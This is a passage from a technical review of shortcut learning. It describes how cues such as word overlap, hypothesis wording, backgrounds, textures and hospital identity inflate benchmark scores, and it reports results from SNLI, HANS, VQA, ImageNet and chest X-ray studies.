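A larger dataset does make the cue easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test that compares the observed share with 50%. Suppose 52% of the reviews containing some word are positive. With 100 such reviews, that share is 0.4 standard errors from 50%, which could easily be chance. With 10,000, it is 4 standard errors away, which is very unlikely to be chance.

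They applied the test to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Many words were linked to a label, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", even after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words.

To see whether models use these links, Gardner and colleagues gave single words instead of sentences to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly linked to it with the 50 least linked. The model gave the label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the most strongly linked words. For a model trained on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the one difference they report was 2.2 points. Single words are very unnatural inputs, as they acknowledge, so the differences may not show how the models treat the same words in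 real sentences.

Eisenstein (2022) replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this definition of a spurious correlation is too broad. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will be correlated with praise in sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation between "pizza" and praise is spurious in the causal sense, and it is more likely than the other to fail on reviews by other people.

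Eisenstein also showed that single words carry no information about the label only if phrases such as "was" and "wasn't" are balanced perfectly against positive and negative adjectives. Real text almost never meets that condition, so nearly every word is correlated with the label to some degree. He concludes that finding the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

For anyone assessing a dataset, Eisenstein's argument is stronger. Counting words can identify suspicious ones, but someone still has to decide which of them would mislead a model in use. Either way, the formula for biased collection holds, and more data of the same kind will not weaken a cue.

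### Equal scores from unequal data

In the illustration, both models would score 80% on a benchmark where the cue matches 80% of the labels, even though one model uses the intended feature and the other the shortcut, and one dataset is varied and the other narrow. The same dataset can also produce models with different scores, because the rule a model learns depends on more than the dataset's contents.

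#### Size

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs a fixed number of bits to write down, plus some extra bits for every example that it predicts imperfectly. The learner picks the rule with the lowest total:

cost of the rule + (number of examples) × (extra cost per example).

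Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the grass rule takes 100 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per picture, while a rule based on the animal's shape takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1 per picture. With 1,000 pictures, the totals are 600 bits for grass and 1,100 for shape, so the learner uses the grass rule. With 10,000 pictures, the totals are 5,100 and 2,000, so it uses the shape rule. The switch happens at 2,250 pictures. Two samples from the same source could therefore lead to different rules only because one is larger.

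More data can also make things worse. Suppose each website that supplied pictures added its own watermarks, and a rule that uses all of them takes 5,000 bits to describe but wastes none on the pictures. Beyond 40,000 pictures, that rule needs fewer bits in total than the shape rule, so the learner switches from shape to the watermarks, which would fail on pictures from a new website.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits to which they had added colours and watermarks, varying the reliability of the features and the number of watermark patterns. The dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which networks actually switched. This strongly supports the theory, but only for data in which the researchers had built the cues themselves. The theory also assumes that each rule uses separate features, while the networks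 changed over gradually.

This fits the result of Gardner and colleagues. Collecting more data in the same way does not change how strong a cue is in the dataset, but a model may stop relying on the cue once there is enough data to make a better rule worth learning. So a comparison of two datasets at 10,000 pictures each is fair at that size but may come out differently at a million.

#### Architecture and training settings

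Hermann and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the network. Linear models showed little preference for the shortcut. Adding a layer of nonlinear units created a preference, and making networks deeper strengthened it. Two teams using the same dataset could therefore find that a shallow network learned the core feature and a deeper one learned the shortcut.

The learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, also matters. Geirhos and colleagues write that large learning rates lead networks to simple patterns that many examples share, which seems likely to encourage shortcuts. However, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large rates make models more robust to spurious correlations. It would be hard to predict from theory alone which dataset a given setting will favour.

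#### Random seeds

Training can produce different rules even when the data and every setting are fixed. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on an i.i.d. test.

They explain the idea with a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the average duration of an infection. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with infections lasting ten days gives growth of 0.2 per day (0.3 − 1/10), and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 with infections lasting two days (0.7 − 1/2). Both scenarios would fit the early case counts equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population would be infected at once in the first and under 5% in the second.

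They found something similar in 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. Their accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ImageNet score gave little indication of how well it would classify damaged pictures.

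The strength of a shortcut can vary between runs too. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them agreed closely with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The team then compared how strongly each version associated professions with men or women with US employment figures. These correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

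A gap of several points between datasets on a benchmark like ImageNet is very unlikely to be luck, since the seed changes the score by only about a tenth of a point. But o.o.d. tests, which researchers need to expose shortcuts, can be much noisier. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points on the pixelated pictures, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, even if both runs use the same dataset. Comparing datasets on such a test therefore requires several runs on each.

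However, repeated runs will not reveal every shortcut. In the 80% and 95% illustration, the cue is the best predictor in dataset B, so the model should learn it in every run, and the results would agree. Results are more likely to differ between runs when several rules work about equally well, as shape and location do for the stars and moons.

### What the theory leaves open

The theory gives conditions under which a shortcut can make a narrower dataset look better, but not how often real datasets and benchmarks meet them. Estimating that requires knowing how often a training set and a benchmark share a cue, how much more one dataset's model relies on the cue than the other's, and how much better the cue predicts the benchmark labels than the intended feature does. Nobody can calculate these quantities for a large collection of photographs or web text without first knowing what the cues are.

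Part of the difficulty is that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a feature or a shortcut. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial data because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one for networks with a single hidden layer. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), shortcut features still have no unified formal definition.

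The number of cues a dataset shares with a benchmark probably depends on how the benchmark was made. A test set split off at random from the dataset will share almost all of its cues. A benchmark that other people built from other sources will share fewer, but some overlap is likely because cows stand on grass in most people's photographs, and two teams that gather text from the same websites will pick up many of the same writing habits. To measure how much shared cues affect scores, researchers need experiments in which they know what the cue is and can remove it.

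## Controlled experiments on shortcuts in text and image datasets

Researchers measure how much a cue adds to a score by hiding the rest of the input, building a test on which the cue gives wrong answers, or planting a cue themselves. Most of these experiments use one training set and vary the test or the model. Such experiments can show that a shortcut raises a score while the intended ability stays weak. Showing that a worse dataset can produce a higher score requires training the same model on two versions of the data, which few researchers have done.

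### Labelling a sentence pair from one sentence

For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption, called the premise, and wrote three more sentences, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). A model has to label each pair of premise and hypothesis, which should be impossible without the premise.

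Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Such a model, which gets only part of the input, is called a partial-input baseline. The classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset that covers more kinds of text, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

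The classifier succeeded because crowd workers wrote hypotheses in predictable ways. To contradict a caption, they often added "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. The word "cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long because workers added a reason or a purpose. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors". "Outdoors" and "animal" were among the five words most strongly linked to entailment.

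A high partial-input score shows that a cue exists, but a model that sees both sentences might ignore it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore tested three such models separately on the items the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best model scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that the cues helped, but it probably overstates how much. In the second group, the hypothesis's wording often points to the wrong label, so a model that gave the cues any weight would do worse there than on pairs without cues. The model still scored far above chance on this group, so it had learned a good deal about how the two sentences relate.

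Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on other language models' sentences than on SNLI, so language models may share writing patterns. If language models wrote both a new training set and the benchmark, those shared patterns could raise the score of any model trained on that set.

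The ordinary SNLI score is a poor measure of whether a model uses these cues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model was still most confident about contradictions, relying on words such as "not" and "never". Training the full model to give less weight to pairs with such cues changed its SNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points.

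### Word overlap and the HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This rule usually works in the MultiNLI training set, where they counted 2,158 pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. But it fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor".

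They used templates to write HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs. In half the pairs, the overlap rule or one of two narrower rules gives the wrong answer. One narrower rule accepts any hypothesis that is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the other accepts any complete grammatical unit of it. The team trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84.1% on the MultiNLI test. On HANS, all four were nearly always right when the rules worked. When the rules failed, most of the models' accuracies were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

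The sentences are somewhat hard for people too, with crowd workers averaging 76% and three linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the rules gave the right answer, so difficulty alone does not explain the models' lopsided results.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models on MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates. None of the new pairs appeared in the HANS test itself. Most of the retrained models did very well on HANS. The exception was DA, which ignores word order and so cannot solve some of the pairs.

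| Model | MultiNLI score, original training data | MultiNLI score, with HANS-like pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| ESIM | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| SPINN | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| DA | 72.4% | 66.0% |

BERT and ESIM each had nearly the same MultiNLI score with either training set, although the two sets produced very different behaviour on HANS. SPINN, which processes sentences as grammatical trees, scored 3.1 points higher on MultiNLI when trained on the original data, so anyone choosing its training data by that score would have picked the set that left it dependent on word overlap.

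The added pairs only partly fixed the problem. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the training data, BERT handled some of the missing kinds of sentence but scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis. It had probably learned a new shortcut, treating any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. On a separate dataset of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), the added pairs improved BERT's accuracy greatly for short sentences and modestly for long ones.

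Larger models have partly overcome the overlap cue. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa-large, a bigger successor to BERT, on SNLI. It scored 88.4% on the HANS pairs where the general overlap rule fails, but only 28.2% and 21.7% where the two narrower rules fail. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that the smaller BERT-base still relies on the cue, scoring 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the pairs where general overlap misleads. A training method that finds shortcuts and discourages the model from using them raised accuracy on those pairs to 54.3%, with large differences between runs, while MultiNLI accuracy fell slightly to 83.7%.

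The evidence on large language models is weaker. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) finds that Qwen2.5-72B tended to do worse on inferences involving metaphor when the two sentences in each pair shared fewer words. The model may have relied on this overlap, or the pairs with little overlap may have been harder.

### The first Visual Question Answering dataset

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions about them. A model gets an image and a question, such as "What sport is this?", and has to answer in a few words.

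Many answers in the VQA dataset were easy to guess from the first words of the question. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that for questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading further or looking at the image gave 87% accuracy. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they asked about a clock tower only if there was one. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many".

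Goyal and colleagues built a more balanced successor, VQA v2.0. For each question, they showed crowd workers 24 pictures similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model given only the question gives the same answer for both pictures, so it gets at least one wrong.

The balancing was incomplete. Workers could not find a suitable picture for 22% of the questions. For example, a question about the colour of a banana needed a picture of a banana that was not yellow. For about 9% of questions, the most common answer for the new picture was the same as for the original.

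The team trained models on the original dataset and on a balanced training set of about the same size. The table shows the accuracy of a model given only the questions and of MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA competition.

| Training data | Test data | Question only | MCB, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2% | 60.4% |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Balanced, similar size | Balanced | 41.5% | 56.1% |
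| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 43.0% | 59.1% |

On the original test, the question-only model came within 12 points of the competition winner. On the balanced test, MCB scored 1.9 points higher when trained on balanced data than when trained on a similar amount of original data. Doubling the balanced data added another 3.1 points, so quantity mattered more than balance here. Some of the 1.9-point gain may also have come from collecting the balanced training and test sets in the same way.

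The comparison does not include a model trained on the balanced data and tested on the original questions. Its score would show whether the original benchmark favoured the original training set, the mistake Zhao and colleagues warn about.

A cue can also hide real differences between models. In the 2016 competition, the top four entries were within 0.15 points of one another on yes/no questions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that all four exploited the same regularities in the questions, which made very different models look equally good.

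### Current benchmarks that models can answer without the image

Many questions about images can still be answered without the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models without the image reached 66.7% accuracy on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares five vision-language models with a language model without access to the X-rays. The language model scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five, but the best vision-language model scored 68.8%.

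In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two reasons for such results. A model may use general knowledge, for example to estimate the height of a refrigerator without seeing it, or it may learn patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers. The answer is "2" for more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos. In another benchmark, CV-Bench, the task is to pick the closer of two objects, and the books were the answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them.

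Brown and colleagues tried to separate what a model can learn from patterns in a benchmark's questions from what it already knows. They trained a text-only language model on four fifths of the questions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every question had been tested. Training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench from 24.7 to 42.7, so that benchmark had many patterns to learn. The score on MMMU barely changed, from 34.2 to 33.6. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, presumably from knowledge it already had.

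Patterns that a model can learn from the training set distort comparisons between datasets more than anything it learned beforehand. If two teams train the same starting model on different data, its earlier training will help both scores about equally, but a pattern that the benchmark shares with only one of the training sets will help only that team's score.

Brown and colleagues show how large that help can be. They trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about videos, on 10,000 questions that followed VSI-Bench's templates but were about other scenes. They then scored it with and without the videos.

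| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With video | 36.7 | 57.1 | 20.4 |
| Without video | 25.9 | 44.7 | 18.8 |

Training on the 10,000 questions raised the model's score by 20.4 points with video and by almost as much without it. The model's advantage from seeing the video grew by only 1.6 points, so the overall gain is weak evidence that the questions teach spatial vision. After the team removed the questions that were easiest to guess, the same training raised the score by 17.4 points with video and 11.7 without, so more of the gain depended on vision.

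Benchmark makers can avoid much of this. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored only 1% to 9% on a new benchmark when the images were withheld. But these scores may understate how much can be guessed from the text, because a vision-language model can behave oddly when the image is missing. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) finds that LLaVA does worse on text-only questions than Vicuna, the language model it was built on. A text-only language model, like the one Brown and colleagues used, is a safer check.

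### Backgrounds

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment closest to the cow-and-camel comparison. It used ImageNet photographs of nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, with 5,045 training pictures per class. Models trained only on the backgrounds, with the objects removed, still classified 40% to 50% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

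The team also cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one version, a bird appeared on the background of another bird picture. In the second, the background came from a random class. In the third, it always came from a particular wrong class. The team trained a network of the same type on each version and tested each network on all versions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

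| Training pictures | Unmodified test | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Wrong-class backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 |
| Same-class backgrounds | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 |
| Random backgrounds | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 |

The second and third training sets are the same size and both consist of pictures of objects pasted onto backgrounds, but the background indicates the label only in the second. The network trained on the second set scored 3.1 points higher than the one trained on the third when tested on images with same-class backgrounds, but 20.2 points lower when tested on images with random backgrounds. The third set combines objects and backgrounds in more varied ways, so a benchmark with the same background cue as the second set would have given the less diverse dataset the higher score.

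The unearned lead on unmodified photographs was only 1.8 points, which could be chance with 4,050 test pictures. The network trained on unmodified photographs led by 12.7 points on that test, but some of this lead must come from the absence of rough edges and other traces of editing.

Even a lead of 3.1 points is more than the formula in the theory section predicts. In the formula, a cue inflates a score only if it is more accurate than the intended feature. Here a network trained on backgrounds alone scored about 46% on the test with same-class backgrounds, well below the 71% that the third network reached mainly by using the objects. The formula assumes that a model classifies each picture by one feature or the other. A real network can combine them, for instance by using the background when the object is blurred, so a less accurate cue can also raise its score.

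When Xiao and colleagues trained models on 16 times as much data of the same kind, accuracy rose, but the difference in accuracy between the tests with same-class and random backgrounds stayed almost the same. Models trained on all of ImageNet depended less on backgrounds. Their accuracy differed by 6 to 14 points between the two tests, compared with 13 to 22 points for models trained on the nine classes alone. More accurate models also tended to be less easily misled by backgrounds. In the team's tests, neither finer categories nor more pictures explained much of ImageNet's advantage.

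### Texture and colour

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks usually classified these pictures by texture, while people classified them by shape. The same kind of network learned to use shape when trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with altered textures. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) cropped the training pictures less severely and added some blur, noise and colour distortion. Their networks then classified most pictures with conflicting shape and texture by shape.

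Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion. They point out that texture covered the background of the mixed pictures as well as the object, which strengthened the texture cue. Participants in the original study answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they suppressed texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small patches of each picture, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%. Standard networks therefore seem to rely mainly on the shapes of small parts, and better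 training has reduced that reliance considerably.

Changing the textures in the training data can lower a model's score on a standard test while raising its score on a harder one. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) compares ordinary and stylized training on nine ImageNet classes. Adding stylized pictures lowered accuracy on the ordinary test from 90.8% to 88.4% but raised it on corrupted pictures, such as noisy or blurred ones, from 54.2% to 61.1%. Anyone choosing between the two training sets by the ordinary test alone would have picked the one that made the model less robust. The change in texture may not be the reason for the gain in robustness, since Burgert and colleagues cite evidence that stylized training can improve robustness without making networks rely more on shape.

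*Learning De-biased Representations* also varies the strength of a planted cue, the background colour of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. Each digit had its own colour, which appeared with a set probability, and otherwise the picture got a different colour. One test kept the link between colour and digit, and the other assigned colours at random.

| Training digits with their usual colour | Test with the same link | Test with random colours |
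|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 100% | 89.1% |
| 99.5% | 100% | 72.1% |
| 99.7% | 100% | 33.4% |
| 99.9% | 100% | 10.4% |

The i.i.d. score was perfect every time, while the model's ability to read digits ranged from good to no better than guessing. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures, so the best of these training sets had about 600 with an unusual colour and the worst about 60. Those few hundred extra counterexamples accounted for nearly all of the difference in how well the model read digits.

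This experiment does not show how much the effect depends on the cue's availability, which Hermann and colleagues varied separately from its reliability. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a cue becomes more available to a model when it correlates more strongly with the label, so availability and reliability may be hard to separate in real data.

### Adversarial filtering

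All of these experiments require someone to suspect a particular cue. Adversarial filtering instead removes the examples that a simple model can easily classify, so researchers can directly compare the original dataset with a version that has fewer shortcuts.

A widely used version, AFLite, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a large test of common-sense reasoning. AFLite trains a language model on a small part of the dataset and uses it to turn every other item into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of these items and has each one predict the labels of the items it has not seen. It removes the items that the classifiers most often get right, and repeats the process until few predictable items remain or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

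Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI this way, reducing it from 550,000 pairs to 182,000, and also drew a random sample of the same size. They trained RoBERTa-large on each set five times. The table shows average accuracy on the HANS pairs for which each rule gives the wrong answer.

| Training set | General word overlap | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
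| Random sample | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Models trained on the filtered set scored 25 to 38 points higher than models trained on the random sample. They also scored higher than models trained on the full set, which was three times as large. Results varied a lot between runs, especially for grammatical units, where the filtered set's standard deviation was 15 points.

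Results were mixed on tests less focused on shortcuts. The random sample scored highest on inferences that need world knowledge, with 56.4% against 53.9% for the filtered set, and the full set scored highest on sentence structure, with 72.6% against 69.9%.

Le Bras and colleagues measured i.i.d. scores using a stricter filter that left 92,000 pairs. RoBERTa scored 92.6% with the full dataset, 88.3% with a random sample of 92,000 pairs and 62.6% with the filtered pairs. Judged by these scores, the filtered data would rank last, even though the milder filter had produced the best results on HANS.

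But the 62.6% is for filtered test pairs, on which human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. The filter removed pairs based on RoBERTa's own features, so the remaining ones were bound to be hard for RoBERTa. A filter based on an older, weaker model lowered RoBERTa's score by 13.7 points and human accuracy by 5.8 points. The 13.7-point drop is probably a better measure of how much the shortcuts had helped, though part of it still comes from the questions being harder.

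Filtering helped less with images. Le Bras and colleagues filtered out easy pictures from ImageNet, keeping 40% of the dataset, and tested on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard classifiers get wrong. Their strongest network scored 10.4% when trained on the filtered pictures, 8.5% when trained on a random 40%, and 20.6% when trained on the full dataset.

Gururangan and colleagues had already raised two objections to filtering. If a filter removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will remain mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a cue for those labels. Models can also learn useful facts from easy items, such as that a dog is an animal. They preferred to balance cues across labels, as Goyal and colleagues did with pairs of pictures. In *ShortcutLens*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2022) also warn that filters may discard simple but representative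 items and miss other irrelevant patterns.

More recent results support both the method and the objections. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule based only on word overlap had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 56.95% before filtering. After filtering, it scored 54.09% on the normal version and 39.66% on the hard version.

Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. The trained model's advantage from seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same share at random left it at 12.4. An automatic filter raised it to between 14.1 and 14.7. But the hand-written filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the new benchmark tests a different mix of skills. On MMMU, which had few patterns to learn, the automatic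 filter did no better than random removal.

A filter can also make a benchmark hard for the wrong reasons. HellaSwag, which several of the web-text comparisons use, pairs each passage with wrong endings written by a program, and those that a model could easily reject were replaced. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) finds that some HellaSwag items contain nonsensical text, and that others have no good ending or more than one. A model can score on items with no good ending by avoiding the worst ones, and can lose points for a sensible choice on items with several good endings.

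## Studies that add data from a second source

Dataset makers often pool data from several sources to add variety, but pooling can create a shortcut that none of the sources had. Suppose one hospital's scanner leaves a faint mark on every X-ray. Within that hospital, the mark doesn't help predict disease, because it appears on the X-rays of sick and healthy patients alike. But if the dataset also includes X-rays from a second hospital, where the disease is rarer and the scanner leaves no mark, the mark becomes a sign of disease.

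### Two hospitals with different disease rates

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 patients, and 40% of the patients from A have the disease but only 5% of those from B. A model that has learned only to recognise the hospital gives every patient from A a risk of 0.40 and every patient from B a risk of 0.05.

Medical researchers usually score such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of sick patients whose predicted risk is above it against the share of healthy patients whose predicted risk is above it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

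The pooled data contain 450 sick and 1,550 healthy patients, who form 697,500 pairs.

| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Number of pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 400 × 950 = 380,000 | 1 |
| A | A | 400 × 600 = 240,000 | 0.5 |
| B | B | 50 × 950 = 47,500 | 0.5 |
| B | A | 50 × 600 = 30,000 | 0 |

The credits total 523,750, and dividing by 697,500 gives an AUC of about 0.75. Within either hospital, every patient has the same predicted risk, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. The model would be useless to a doctor at A or B, but it looks moderately good on the pooled test. A model trained only on patients from A could not learn this rule, so a benchmark that mixes the two hospitals favours the pooled dataset for a reason unrelated to diagnosis.

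The size of this effect depends on the scoring rule. The hospital cue raises AUC a lot, but used alone it does not improve accuracy. Calling everyone from hospital A sick and everyone from hospital B healthy is right for 67.5% of patients, while calling everyone healthy is right for 77.5%.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this effect in real X-rays. They collected 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to go to the radiology department, which may explain much of the gap. The labelling program for Mount Sinai also counted cases where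 the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

One study trained the same kind of network on NIH images alone, on Mount Sinai images alone, and on the two combined. The table gives each network's AUC on new patients.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
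| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

On the pooled test, training on the combined data gave an AUC 0.069 higher than training on the Mount Sinai data alone. On Mount Sinai images the gain was only 0.003, and on NIH images the combined data gave a slightly lower AUC than NIH data alone. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. Given the disease rates and the numbers of test images, roughly 73% of the pairs of sick and healthy patients in that test match a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH, and ranking by hospital gets all of those right.

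The pooled score therefore greatly exaggerates what the network gained from the second source. There may still have been some gain, because the network trained on both sources also had the highest AUC in Indiana, where neither hospital's cue should have helped it. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the confidence interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885), and the lead over the other networks could be chance.

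Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals differed from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
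| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

All five sets have the same two hospitals in equal shares, so they are equally diverse by that measure, but the score rose by up to 0.16 when the hospital became a better cue. Zhao and colleagues' paper lacks an experiment in which a score rises while diversity stays the same, and this one comes close. However, its test patients had the same imbalance as its training patients, whereas researchers comparing datasets normally use one fixed benchmark. The AUC in Indiana fell as the imbalance grew, though the size of the fall is uncertain because there were only 39 cases.

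Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. A metal token that technicians place beside the patient was a strong clue, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Even data from a single hospital can contain such a cue. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. Zech and colleagues later learned that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the type of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

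### Four X-ray collections and nine labels

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested pooling much more widely. They used four public collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest), each with 100,000 to 243,000 images. The nine yes-or-no labels were seven diseases, "any" of the seven, and "no finding".

For each label, the researchers trained one network on a single dataset and another on that dataset plus a second one, then tested both networks on new patients from both datasets. With four starting datasets, three possible additions to each and nine labels, there were 108 settings, and they ran each one with three random seeds.

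They measured worst-group accuracy. Each test divided patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the label, and a network's score was its accuracy on the group where it did worst. A network that diagnoses by hospital alone scores very badly, because it misses every sick patient at the hospital with the lower disease rate.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%). This was close to a best case for pooling, since the added images came from one of the two hospitals in the test. The networks trained on both sources also had more images. When Compton and colleagues cut the pooled data to the size of the original collection, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of settings.

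They attribute the declines to the hospital cue, which correctly classifies sick patients at the hospital with the higher disease rate and healthy patients at the other. In 37 of the 47 declines, accuracy rose for these patients and fell for the rest, whom the cue misclassifies.

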